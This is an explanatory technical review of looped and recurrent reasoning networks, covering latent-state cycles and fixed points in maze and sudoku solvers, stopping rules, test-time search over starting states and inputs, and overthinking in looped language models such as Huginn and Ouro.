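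A state has too many dimensions to plot directly, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plotting the state along three of these directions revealed two patterns in DT-Net. On one 19 × 19 maze, the state jumped back and forth between two points, so the distance it moved per iteration was constant and well above zero. On one 69 × 69 maze, the state jumped between two separate loops and landed at a different place on each loop every time. DT-Net solved both mazes.

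To classify hundreds of runs without inspecting plots, Knutson and colleagues used Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a set of points. The calculation places a small ball around each of the 400 states and enlarges the balls until neighbouring ones merge. B₀ counts the separate pieces, and B₁ counts the loops that enclose a hole. Both depend on the size of the balls. Very small balls give 400 pieces if all the states differ, and very large balls give a single piece. The method therefore counts only pieces and loops that persist over a wide range of sizes.

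A fixed point gives one piece and no loop, even if the state has only come very close to it. Alternation between two points gives two pieces and no loop, and alternation between two loops gives two pieces and two loops. Betti numbers ignore the order of the states, so they can't distinguish jumping back and forth from staying at one point for 200 iterations and then at the other. The state moves a constant distance at each iteration, which shows that it jumps back and forth.

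The table gives the number of mazes, out of 100, on which DT-Net's states formed each shape.

| Shape | B₀ | B₁ | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points | 2 | 0 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| One loop | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pieces, one loop | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
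| Two loops | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze. IT-Net, a simpler equilibrium model that Knutson and colleagues trained themselves, did too. DT-Net reached one on only 15 of the 600 mazes in the table, and all 15 were the same size as the training mazes.

DT-Net's latent state never settled at a single point on large mazes. With 3,000 iterations, the network still solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99, while PI-Net's accuracy declined beyond 59 × 59.

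DT-Net shows that a network can solve large mazes without settling at a single point, but whether settling would help or hurt an otherwise identical network remains open. Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between long-run behaviour and accuracy, and conclude that the type of behaviour doesn't seem to matter, but their data don't establish this. DT-Net made no mistakes in these tests, so there were no errors to link to a type of behaviour, and PI-Net's behaviour didn't vary because it always reached a fixed point. Comparing the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of settling, because they also differ in their training and in how they compute the end state.

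The solver also matters because Broyden's method, which PI-Net uses, can find fixed points that repel plain iteration. DT-Net could have such a point too, perhaps between the two points it visits, but it runs by plain iteration and would never settle there. The earlier rule z → −2z/(1+z²), which eventually alternates between 1 and −1, has such a point at 0. The slope there is −2, so every small disturbance changes sign and roughly doubles with each iteration.

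### Many states, one answer

The latent state can keep changing without changing the answer because the output head discards much of the information in the state. DT-Net's state for a 9 × 9 maze contains 73,728 numbers, which the head reduces to 576 labels, one for each pixel, so an enormous number of states decode to the same path. Knutson and colleagues point out that the ordinary training loss does not favour one of these states over another, or favour staying at one of them.

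An answer is safe at any number of further iterations if the state has entered a set S with two properties:

- every state in S decodes to the right answer, and
- the recurrent block maps every state in S to another state in S.

A model can keep giving the correct answer if its latent state stays at one point that decodes correctly, or if it alternates between two points that both do. Bansal and colleagues' flat accuracy curves suggest that DT-Net's two alternating states both decode correctly. If one of them usually gave a wrong answer, the curves would zigzag or level off much lower.

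Labovich's claim that only fixed points are safe is therefore too strong, but most of the accompanying theory carries over to cycles. Suppose the state alternates between A and B for an input x. Applying the block twice takes A back to A, so A is a fixed point of the two-step rule

F(z, x) = f(f(z, x), x).

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of F at A is J_B·J_A, the product of the block's Jacobians at the two points. If the spectral radius of this product is below 1, the cycle attracts nearby states as a fixed point would. The rule z → −2z/(1+z²) has slope 0 at both 1 and −1, so the product is 0 and the cycle attracts strongly. The results on input-dependence also apply to F, so with recall the two points can move smoothly when the input changes.

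A correct answer is harder to guarantee when the state moves around a loop without ever repeating exactly. The state never returns to the same point, so treating any fixed number of iterations as a single step doesn't produce a fixed point. Checking the answer at a few iterations is not enough, since another part of the loop could decode differently. The answer stays correct if the loop changes the scores by much less than the margin between the right label and the next-highest one.

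Labovich does consider the case in which the output is still and the state moves, but only for networks without recall. If w is the head, a *joint fixed point* is a state z for which

w(r(z)) = w(z),

even though r(z) may differ from z. The proof repeats the earlier one with w(r(z)) − w(z) in place of r(z) − z. It assumes that varying the state and the weights together can move this new difference in every direction, and concludes that joint fixed points are isolated for almost all weights. A network without recall would still be choosing from a preset list, even if only its output had to settle.

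The assumption is much less plausible here than it was for ordinary fixed points. Labovich's example of a head that merges states is normalization, which maps all positive multiples of a vector to the same point. Exact normalization always produces vectors of the same length, so near a joint fixed point, small changes in z can change the difference w(r(z)) − w(z) only perpendicular to w(z), to first order, and the assumption fails. For example, the rule (z₁, z₂) → (2z₁, z₂) preserves the direction of every state (c, 0), so with a normalizing head it has a whole line of joint fixed points instead of isolated ones.

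Despite its name, a joint fixed point guarantees only that the output stays unchanged for one iteration, and the next iteration may still change it. The argument also doesn't apply to DT-Net, which has recall.

The state can also move within a single iteration. Blayney and colleagues point out that when a block of several layers reaches a fixed point, each layer settles at its own state, so the activations trace a closed path on every pass. Such a model is at a fixed point when its state is measured once per iteration.

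### Stopping rules that never fire

Even if a cycle does no harm to the answer, it can defeat the usual way of deciding when to stop, which is to wait until successive states are less than some tolerance apart. Consider a state of two numbers, u and v, with input x = 1 and the rule

u → (u + x)/2 and v → −2v/(1 + v²).

The head ignores v and answers "on the path" if u is above 0.8, which is the right answer.

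| Iteration | u | v | Answer | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | off | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | off | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.976 | off | 1.79 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.9997 | on | 1.98 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.000 | on | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 | on | 2.00 |

The answer is correct from iteration 3 onwards, but the state keeps moving by about 2. A stopping rule with a tolerance of 0.01 would never end the run. A system that capped iterations would waste computation until it reached the cap, and if it also rejected unsettled states, it would discard a correct answer.

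Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier detects this cycle, but it misses a cycle of three states and may miss a loop. Checking the decoded answer instead of the state can stop the run too soon. In the example, the answer is "off" at iterations 0, 1 and 2, so a rule that waits for two equal answers in a row would stop at iteration 1 with the wrong answer.

Another option is to make the state settle. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, trained a looped transformer called FPRM that stops when its state has almost stopped changing. On some inputs, its state stayed in a small region without converging. Their remedy is *damping*, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value:

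g(z) = η·f(z) + (1 − η)·z, with η between 0 and 1.

This leaves the fixed points unchanged, because g(z) = z exactly when f(z) = z. It does change which of them attract. An eigenvalue λ of the block's Jacobian becomes 1 − η + ηλ, whose absolute value is below 1 whenever

η < 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|²,

where Re λ is the real part of λ. If every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, a small enough η therefore turns the fixed point into an attractor. Damping can't rescue a fixed point with a real eigenvalue above 1, from which the state moves steadily away without oscillating.

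In the two-number example, v has a fixed point at 0 with slope −2. Setting η to 0.5 changes the slope to −0.5, so v settles and the stopping rule is eventually met. But the slope for u rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the answer now becomes correct at iteration 6 instead of 3. Movahedi and colleagues limit this slowdown by reducing η only after the residual has failed to improve for a set number of steps. They also compute the residual from f(z) − z, before damping. The size of the damped step would be a poor measure of convergence, since a small enough η makes it tiny even when f(z) is far from z.

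Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, examined how much such oscillations delay settling. Near correct fixed points of FPRM, they found a component of the state that changed sign at each iteration and decayed slowly. It also disturbed the rest of the state, which could then settle no faster than the oscillation did. When they removed this component once and let the network continue unmodified, the state settled sooner, by about the amount the Jacobian predicted, and the decoded answer stayed the same.

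However, accuracy fell when Park and Rusch suppressed the oscillation throughout the run, including before the answer had stabilized. The same kind of movement can therefore be part of the computation early in a run and only a delay near the end, and we can't tell which from how it looks.

Their alternative is a network that represents the state at each position of the puzzle as a list of complex numbers. It is designed so that rotating all the numbers at one position by the same angle doesn't affect the answer. Later iterations preserve the rotation, and the computation is otherwise unchanged. The stopping rule removes the best-fitting rotation at each position and then measures the remaining distance. For example, if all the numbers at a position turn by 0.1 radians per iteration, each moves by about 10% of its length, but the remaining distance is zero.

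This network solved 97.9% of hard sudoku puzzles, with a median run time of 1.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for FPRM. The stopping rule ended 98% of runs before the cap of 35,000 steps. Park and Rusch also trained a version that allows only one rotation, shared by all positions. It solved 91.3% of the puzzles, but its stopping rule did not fire on any of them, apparently because the positions kept rotating by different amounts after the answer had settled.

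## Does a settled state mean a correct answer?

Stopping a run when the latent state stops changing makes sense only if settled states usually decode to correct answers. They often do on the kind of puzzle the network was trained on. But some sudoku solvers also settle on wrong grids, and some maze solvers reliably settle on the output of a method that doesn't work for the given maze.

### A gradient that assumes a fixed point

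The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) (Wang et al., 2025) is a recurrent transformer for puzzles. After training on variants of 1,000 very hard sudoku puzzles, it solved 55% of the similarly hard puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme test set. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined how HRM reaches its answers.

HRM starts from a fixed latent state and applies its recurrent block, with recall, for up to 16 iterations, which its designers call segments. Within a segment, two modules update two parts of the state at different rates, but Ren and Liu treat the whole segment as one step. After each segment, the network outputs a halting score that determines whether the run stops.

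During training, HRM decodes a grid after every segment and computes the grid's error. Tracing each error back through all the earlier segments would require total computation that grows with the square of the number of segments, so HRM uses a *one-step gradient* instead. It treats the state entering the latest segment as a constant and adjusts the weights only for their effect within that segment.

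At a fixed point, the full gradient is the implicit gradient of equilibrium models, which also counts the weights' effect through the earlier segments. If G = ∂f/∂w is their direct effect within one segment, it equals

(I − J)^{-1}·G = G + J·G + J²·G + …

The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, G. If the state is a single number, the full sum is about 1.1G when J is 0.1, but 10G when J is 0.9. The approximation therefore assumes that the state is at a fixed point once the answer is right, and that J is small there.

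### Hard puzzles solved, easy puzzles lost

On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM seemed to meet the fixed-point assumption, because later segments didn't change a solution once it had been found. Ren and Liu then tried much easier puzzles, which they made by blanking out one row or a single cell of a completed grid. HRM kept the right answer on only about 75% of them. In one example with a missing row, the grid was correct after the first two segments and wrong afterwards. In another, HRM never got the grid right although only one cell was blank. The network outputs all 81 digits each time, so it can overwrite digits that the puzzle supplied.

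Ren and Liu trace the problem to the training method. Because gradients don't flow between segments, training pushes each segment to go straight from whatever state it receives to the full solution. The training puzzles are all very hard, so a segment receives a nearly finished grid only if an earlier segment has produced one, which rarely happens until late in training. The network is therefore rarely trained to leave a finished grid unchanged.

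To fix this, they added a copy of each training puzzle with a random share of the blanks filled in. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%, and the failures on easy puzzles disappeared. This supports the idea that HRM lacked practice on nearly finished grids. It doesn't show that the one-step gradient was responsible, since the experiment changed the training data and kept the gradient.

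### Sudden solutions and false fixed points

HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from one segment to the next. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays flat for many segments, and then falls abruptly to zero. The average looks smooth because the sudden drops come at different times for different puzzles.

By plotting the latent state along its two main directions of variation, Ren and Liu identified four kinds of run:

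- *Trivial success:* the state reaches the solution within a few segments and stays there.
- *Non-trivial success:* the state lingers around one place for many segments, then jumps away and reaches the solution immediately.
- *Trivial failure:* the state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- *Non-trivial failure:* the state converges to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

The paper doesn't report how often each kind occurs. In a test on one puzzle with a long delay, HRM started from many points on a plane containing the correct fixed point and the false one. States that began nearer the correct point reached it in one or two segments. States that began nearer the false one stayed near it for a long time, sometimes permanently. A clear boundary separated the two groups of starting points.

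To explain why the state can settle on a wrong grid, Ren and Liu count the grid's conflicts. For every row, column and 3 × 3 box, they add up how many times each digit appears beyond the first. The total is zero only for a grid that obeys the rules. This count had a shallow local minimum around the false fixed point. Along the straight line from there to the correct fixed point, it rose slightly and then dropped to zero.

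Swapping two digits in the same row and box of a solved grid can create such a barrier. The row and box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns now has a repeated digit, so the count is 2. Correcting one of the cells repairs its column but puts the same digit twice in the row and twice in the box, which raises the count to 3. Then correcting the other cell as well brings the count to 0. A process that only accepted changes that lowered the count would reject the first correction.

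Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimizes this quantity, and the landscape they show comes from a single puzzle. The count also ignores the puzzle's given digits. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows a settled state of the Tiny Recursive Model, HRM's smaller successor, whose grid contradicted one of the given digits but had zero conflicts, the same count as the right answer. Other researchers have since built the analogy into the network by making each update a step of gradient descent on a learned energy function (*Energy-Based Reasoners*, 2026).

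False fixed points mattered less on mazes. On Maze-Hard, a dataset of 30 × 30 mazes, HRM nearly always found a solution early or not at all, and most failures came from instability late in the run.

### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour resembles guessing more than reasoning, because most segments make no visible progress and extra attempts help a great deal. Adding noise to the latent state tended to make HRM unstable, so they varied the attempts in two other ways. They relabelled the digits, for instance by swapping 3s and 7s, and then undid the change in the answer. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. They chose the final answer by majority vote among the runs that halted within the limit.

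| Method | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme | With simplified training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The effect of relabelling is their best evidence. A relabelled sudoku is the same puzzle, and the training data already included such variants, yet HRM's success often depended on the labels. Someone who solved the puzzle by logic would do equally well with any labels.

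However, the attempts were far from independent. Nine independent attempts, each with a 55% chance of success, would include at least one right answer 99.9% of the time, but relabelling raised accuracy only to 73.2%. The vote may have discarded some right answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that HRM failed on certain puzzles under almost any labelling.

A flat error curve is also weak evidence that nothing useful is happening. A conventional sudoku program searches systematically by trying a digit, following the consequences and backtracking, yet its grid can be wrong until shortly before it finishes. *Equilibrium Reasoners*, by Huang and colleagues, includes one run of the Tiny Recursive Model that looks like loose trial and error. The network repeatedly overwrote its earlier entries, and one cell switched between 2 and 6, with a single 3 along the way. Commenting briefly on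 Ren and Liu, Huang and colleagues accept that HRM has several fixed points and point out that its largest gains came from altered data and multiple runs.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They ran the Tiny Recursive Model on 1,000 hard sudoku puzzles for 512 iterations instead of the usual 16. The version with attention had solved 59.2% of the puzzles by iteration 16 and 87.5% by iteration 512. It eventually solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved at first.

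These runs confirm that solutions arrive suddenly. When the network solved a puzzle late, its state moved at a roughly constant rate, made an unusually large jump when the network found the answer, and then slowed sharply. Most of the failures at iteration 16 were unfinished searches, not false fixed points. The states for those puzzles were still moving strongly, and the states for puzzles that the network never solved had not settled even by iteration 512.

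The timing is also evidence against the simplest version of guessing, in which every unsolved puzzle has the same chance of being solved at each iteration. The network had found half of its late solutions by iteration 62. At that rate, it would have solved about 99% of the 408 puzzles by iteration 512, but it solved only 69%. The chance of success must therefore have differed between puzzles or fallen over time. Official difficulty ratings don't explain this, since the puzzles the network never solved had slightly lower ratings than the others.

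Of the 875 puzzles the network solved, 859 stayed solved from then on, and the other 16 became wrong for a time but were right again by the end. The network's state usually settled on right grids and kept changing on wrong ones, which a process that only guessed could not do. Trial and error with a learned, imperfect check seems a better description than guessing, at least for this model. HRM may get stuck more often, but we can't tell without counts for its four kinds of run.

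### Settling on the answer of the wrong algorithm

In the sudoku cases, the network usually had a correct fixed point but failed to reach it. The maze solvers instead do what they learned to do and still get the wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues tested two of them, DT-Net (Bansal and colleagues) and the path-independent PI-Net (Anil and colleagues), on mazes that differed from the training mazes in something other than size.

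In all the training mazes, the start square is a dead end with only one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues let it be anywhere, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. These mazes are no larger, and no harder for a person to solve. The more open neighbours the start square had, the further accuracy fell, and extra iterations did not restore it. Some wrong outputs missed the path by a pixel or two, while others lacked large parts of it.

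The other change removed each wall with some probability p, which creates loops and therefore more than one route. Any shortest path counted as correct. Accuracy dropped steeply for both networks as soon as p rose above zero. DT-Net's output was the same after 30 iterations as after many more, so it had settled on a wrong answer.

DT-Net's mistakes on these mazes resemble those of *dead-end filling*, a simple method that repeatedly blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, except for the start and the end. In a maze without loops, this removes every side branch and leaves only the path. But every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never removes the loop, and the output shows both ways around it. DT-Net's outputs also retained the loops. Knutson and colleagues compared the two on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and wall-removal probabilities, and the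 outputs were identical on 98.8% of them, including many that both got wrong.

The network could therefore learn a rule that solves every training maze but doesn't find the shortest path in every maze. Knutson and colleagues compare this to goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. However, DT-Net's behavior doesn't fully match dead-end filling. That method works from any start square if the maze has no loops, but DT-Net failed on 28% of the small mazes with an unrestricted start.

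PI-Net's outputs looked similar but were often missing parts of the path, so exact agreement was low. Although PI-Net was trained for path independence, its accuracy on mazes with loops fell almost exactly as DT-Net's did. Comparing runs from different starting states, as the per-example alignment check does, cannot reveal an error that every run makes.

Knutson and colleagues then retrained DT-Net and IT-Net on 9 × 9 mazes with loops. IT-Net is a simpler equilibrium model that they used in place of PI-Net, whose training code was hard to adapt. Even p = 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 removable walls, so only about 15% of the training mazes contain a loop at this setting.

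Training with higher p made both networks more accurate across the whole range of test mazes but less able to solve mazes larger than those in training. Their outputs also stopped matching any method Knutson and colleagues could identify. DT-Net solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly only when its training mazes had no loops, so the narrow training data may have helped it learn a simple rule that works at any size.

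### When a small residual is good evidence

Huang and colleagues work out what a small residual ‖f(x, z) − z‖ does guarantee. Suppose that near a fixed point z*, the block is a contraction, so it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, with L below 1. Then

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖f(x, z) − z‖ / (1 − L).

When the residual is 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point if L = 0.9, but could be as far away as 1 if L = 0.99.

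Now suppose that z* decodes to the right answer, that the right label leads every other label there by at least γ, and that this lead changes by at most K per unit of distance. Any state less than γ/K from z* then also decodes correctly, so the answer is right whenever the residual is below (1 − L)·γ/K. This argument assumes that z* is correct. If z* decoded to a wrong answer, the same small residual would show only that the state was close to that wrong fixed point.

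How useful the residual is therefore depends on which attractors the network has for a given puzzle. Huang and colleagues distinguish four cases by what the attractors decode to and the size of their *basins*, the sets of starting states that lead to each attractor.

| Attractors for the puzzle | Effect of more iterations | Effect of more starting states |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | None | None |
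| Correct and false ones compete | Helps only in the correct basin | Helps most |
| A correct one with a small basin | Helps once the state is in the basin | Helps, within limits |
| A correct one with a large basin | Helps reliably | Adds little |

All four occurred in a sample of 256 sudoku puzzles, each run from 512 random starting states. DT-Net on a maze with loops probably belongs in the first row, because longer runs wouldn't change its method and new starting states presumably wouldn't either.

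How well a small residual predicts a correct answer depends on training. With the original Tiny Recursive Model, picking the run whose state was changing least could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs had converged to false fixed points. When training included random starting states and noise, this rule matched or beat a majority vote over the same number of runs.

On familiar puzzles, a settled state can be very good evidence that the answer is correct. Shi and colleagues examined 4,320 puzzles that one Tiny Recursive Model still failed to solve with a budget averaging 6,400 iterations per puzzle. The state had almost stopped moving in only 239 of them and was still moving irregularly in 4,073. In 431 of 450 puzzles that the model had solved, the state settled on the right answer within 512 iterations. If the failures come from the full test set of 422,786 puzzles, as seems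 likely from their number, fewer than one settled state in 1,000 was wrong.

The residual was less reliable on other puzzles. Shi and colleagues trained the method of Huang and colleagues on several of them. They measured how often at least one run ended with a valid answer, and how often the method's selection rule returned one. Both figures were 98.8% for Sudoku-Extreme. They were 95.0% and 87.4% for Maze-Hard, and 77.1% and 57.7% for Nurikabe, a puzzle about shading cells. In about one in five Nurikabe puzzles, the method found a valid answer but returned a wrong one.

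### Several fixed points for one input

The 239 settled failures allow a direct test of path independence. Shi and colleagues brought the model to the right answer on many of them by temporarily changing the input, using a method described below. They then restored the original puzzle and ran the model for another 512 iterations. For 203 of the 239 puzzles, they obtained a state that stayed at the right answer. The model was therefore path-dependent on these puzzles, since it had both a wrong and a right settled state for the same input and the starting state determined which one it reached. Such puzzles are so rare that they would hardly affect an average such as the AA score.

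Stability did not distinguish the wrong states from the right ones. The median estimated spectral radius was 0.919 for the wrong states and 0.918 for the right ones, though many of these estimates had not fully converged. A radius this close to 1 also means J is not small, so the second assumption behind the one-step gradient would be doubtful for this model.

Disturbing the state did not correct the answers either. Shi and colleagues added random noise to each wrong settled state at seven strengths, the largest about as big as the state, and ran the model for 64 more iterations. All 3,824 attempts at each strength ended with the same wrong answer as before. Wrong answers in this model therefore recovered from noise just as dependably, although Bansal and colleagues had taken such recovery as a sign that their networks converge to the solution.

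Disturbing the initial state worked better than disturbing the final one, and the chance of rescue fell sharply after only two iterations. A search over starting states therefore has to begin again from the start. If a share q of starting states leads to the right attractor, then B independent runs include at least one right answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)^B.

With q = 0.05 and 128 runs, the chance that at least one run is correct is 99.9%. But if the other 95% of runs all end at the same false fixed point, a majority vote will choose the wrong answer, so the search also needs a reliable way to recognize a correct run. With q = 0, no number of runs is enough. Under path independence, q is either 0 or 1 for every puzzle, so more starting states never help. Competing outcomes also appeared in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026). It ran several recurrent reasoners from grids of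 starting states and excluded cases where fewer than 90% of the states led to the model's final solution.

Shi and colleagues keep the starting state and change the input. Their method, Input-Conditioned Search, picks a cell where the network's two highest-scoring digits have similar scores, writes an alternative digit into the puzzle as if it were given, and runs the model again from its usual starting state. It ranks the results first by whether they respect the added and given digits, then by the halting score, and adds further digits to the most promising ones. If this fails, it tries equivalent versions of the puzzle, similar to Ren and Liu's relabelled ones.

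On the 239 settled failures, the model reached the right answer in 73.9% of cases when it started afresh with one correct digit added, compared with 10.1% when the added digit was incorrect. When it continued from its old wrong state, it never reached the right answer with either kind of digit. The state usually stayed close to where it was, even though the input had changed.

Changing the input can also remove a false fixed point. The earlier rule z → tanh(2z + 0.1·x) has attractors at about 0.966 and −0.946 when x is 1, with a repelling fixed point between them. As x grows, the lower attractor and the repelling point move closer together until they meet at about −0.71, when x reaches 5.33. Beyond that, only the upper attractor remains. Shi and colleagues proved with computer assistance that the same thing happens in small networks trained on 4 × 4 sudoku. But in the full-size model, 98.3%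 of the continued runs stayed at a settled state with the same wrong answer, so the method seems to succeed mainly by restarting.

The table compares ways of using extra computation when no program is available to check the answer. All the methods use the Tiny Recursive Model or a retrained version of it. The figures show the percentage of answers that were valid, averaged over three training runs. Heyawake is another shading puzzle.

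| Method | Sudoku | Maze-Hard | Nurikabe | Heyawake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, up to 16 iterations | 86.0 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| One run, 6,400 iterations | 98.1 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Many runs with noise | 98.3 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 88.7 |
| Many random starts (Huang and colleagues) | 98.8 | 87.4 | 57.7 | 18.8 |
| Changed inputs (Shi and colleagues) | 99.7 | 99.1 | 88.4 | 94.5 |

The single long run returned the answer with the highest halting score from any iteration, which lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. When a program picked out valid answers instead, the long run did at least as well as the short one on every task. The long run had found correct answers but given higher halting scores to wrong ones from later iterations, so a high halting score, like a small residual, does not prove that an answer is correct.

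Shi and colleagues trained the random-start method on the new puzzles themselves, so its very low score on Heyawake may reflect settings that suited sudoku and mazes. The Nurikabe and Heyawake test sets contain only 115 puzzles each, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

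## Do looped language models overthink?

A looped language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of any text. With extra iterations, its accuracy may keep rising, level off or fall. Only a fall counts as overthinking, because levelling off wastes computation but doesn't make the answers worse. Huginn's accuracy rises and then levels off, while Ouro's falls soon after the four iterations it used for most of its training.

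### Huginn's gains level off

Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on standard multiple-choice benchmarks at up to 32 iterations, the average number used in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Guessing | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| SciQ | 25 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
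| PIQA | 50 | 65.1 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 36.1 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 38.8 |

The large jumps between 16 and 32 iterations on the last two benchmarks probably come from the scoring. Answers on benchmarks like these can be scored with or without a correction for length, and it looks as if only the scores at 32 iterations include it. Huginn's 18.6% on OpenBookQA at 4 iterations is below the 26.8% that Geiping and colleagues report elsewhere for a single iteration, and in their HellaSwag plot, accuracy is close to its peak by 8 iterations.

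The point where the gains stop depends on the task. Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling scientific facts, levelled off by 16 iterations. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Huginn solved none of the problems with one iteration and 42% of them with 32, under lenient answer matching. The stopping point also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 or 50 examples.

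None of these tests runs Huginn outside its training range. Training sampled the number of iterations from a long-tailed distribution with a mean of 32, and roughly one draw in twenty exceeded 64. Blayney and colleagues interpret the published curves as flat or still improving beyond 32 iterations. The highest GSM8K score, 47%, came at 64 iterations, but that version averaged the weights of many checkpoints, so it is unclear how much the extra iterations contributed.

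A flat curve can also mean that a model isn't using its loop. In a failed training run before Huginn, perplexity was the same with 1 iteration as with 32 because the block had learned to ignore the state it received. That model could not overthink, but it also gained nothing from looping. Much of Huginn's accuracy clearly comes from its loop. Between 180 and 800 billion training tokens, its accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 54% to 70% with 32 iterations, but only from 34% to 35% with one.

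### States that circle or drift

Geiping and colleagues also followed the latent states of individual tokens for up to 128 iterations and plotted them along their main directions of variation. Many states converged to a point. Others, such as the state of the token "3" in a problem about a 3-egg omelette, kept circling in what the researchers call an "orbit". A few, which they call "sliders", drifted steadily in one direction.

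They suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic and that a slider could count iterations, but they tested neither idea. A counter could cause problems in long runs, because its value would eventually leave the range covered in training.

To check path independence, they restarted the model from several initial states. The same orbits, fixed points and drifts appeared each time. The evidence is a set of plotted examples, not a score such as AA, so it doesn't show how often the end state might depend on the start. In preliminary experiments, they tried giving the block the iteration number as an input, but this interfered with path independence and the models couldn't extrapolate.

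Orbits and sliders seem to be rare. Blayney and colleagues classified the tokens of the GSM8K test questions and found that only about 0.02% of tokens had a Huginn state that did not reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots. With that prompt, 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token.

However, this count uses a generous definition of a fixed point. A token qualifies if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its final state, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A token whose state circled within that range forever would still count as having reached a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting trajectories and warn that the exact percentages depend on this choice.

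### Ouro declines after four iterations

Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained Ouro, a looped language model without recall, at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). The model makes a prediction after every iteration, and the training loss is a weighted sum of the errors of these predictions. The "Thinking" versions received further training on worked solutions and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

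The table shows accuracy in per cent by number of iterations. OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 consist of competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 1.4B base, HellaSwag | 55.2 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
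| 2.6B base, HellaSwag | 68.9 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 1.4B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

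The base models lose at most about three points by iteration 8, and the larger one stays level on HellaSwag. The Thinking models lose much more. The larger one clearly overthinks, falling from 76% to 39% on OlympiadBench.

One possible reason for the difference is answer length. The base models' tests are mostly multiple choice, while a Thinking model writes thousands of tokens and runs the extra iterations on each one. If those iterations added a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruining the solution at every token, an 8,000-token solution would avoid this only 45% of the time. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

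Ouro trained with eight iterations for its first 3 trillion tokens, so iterations 5 to 8 were not entirely new to it. After training became unstable, the team reduced the number to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion tokens. During this later training, the model lost at least some of whatever it had learned about iterations 5 to 8.

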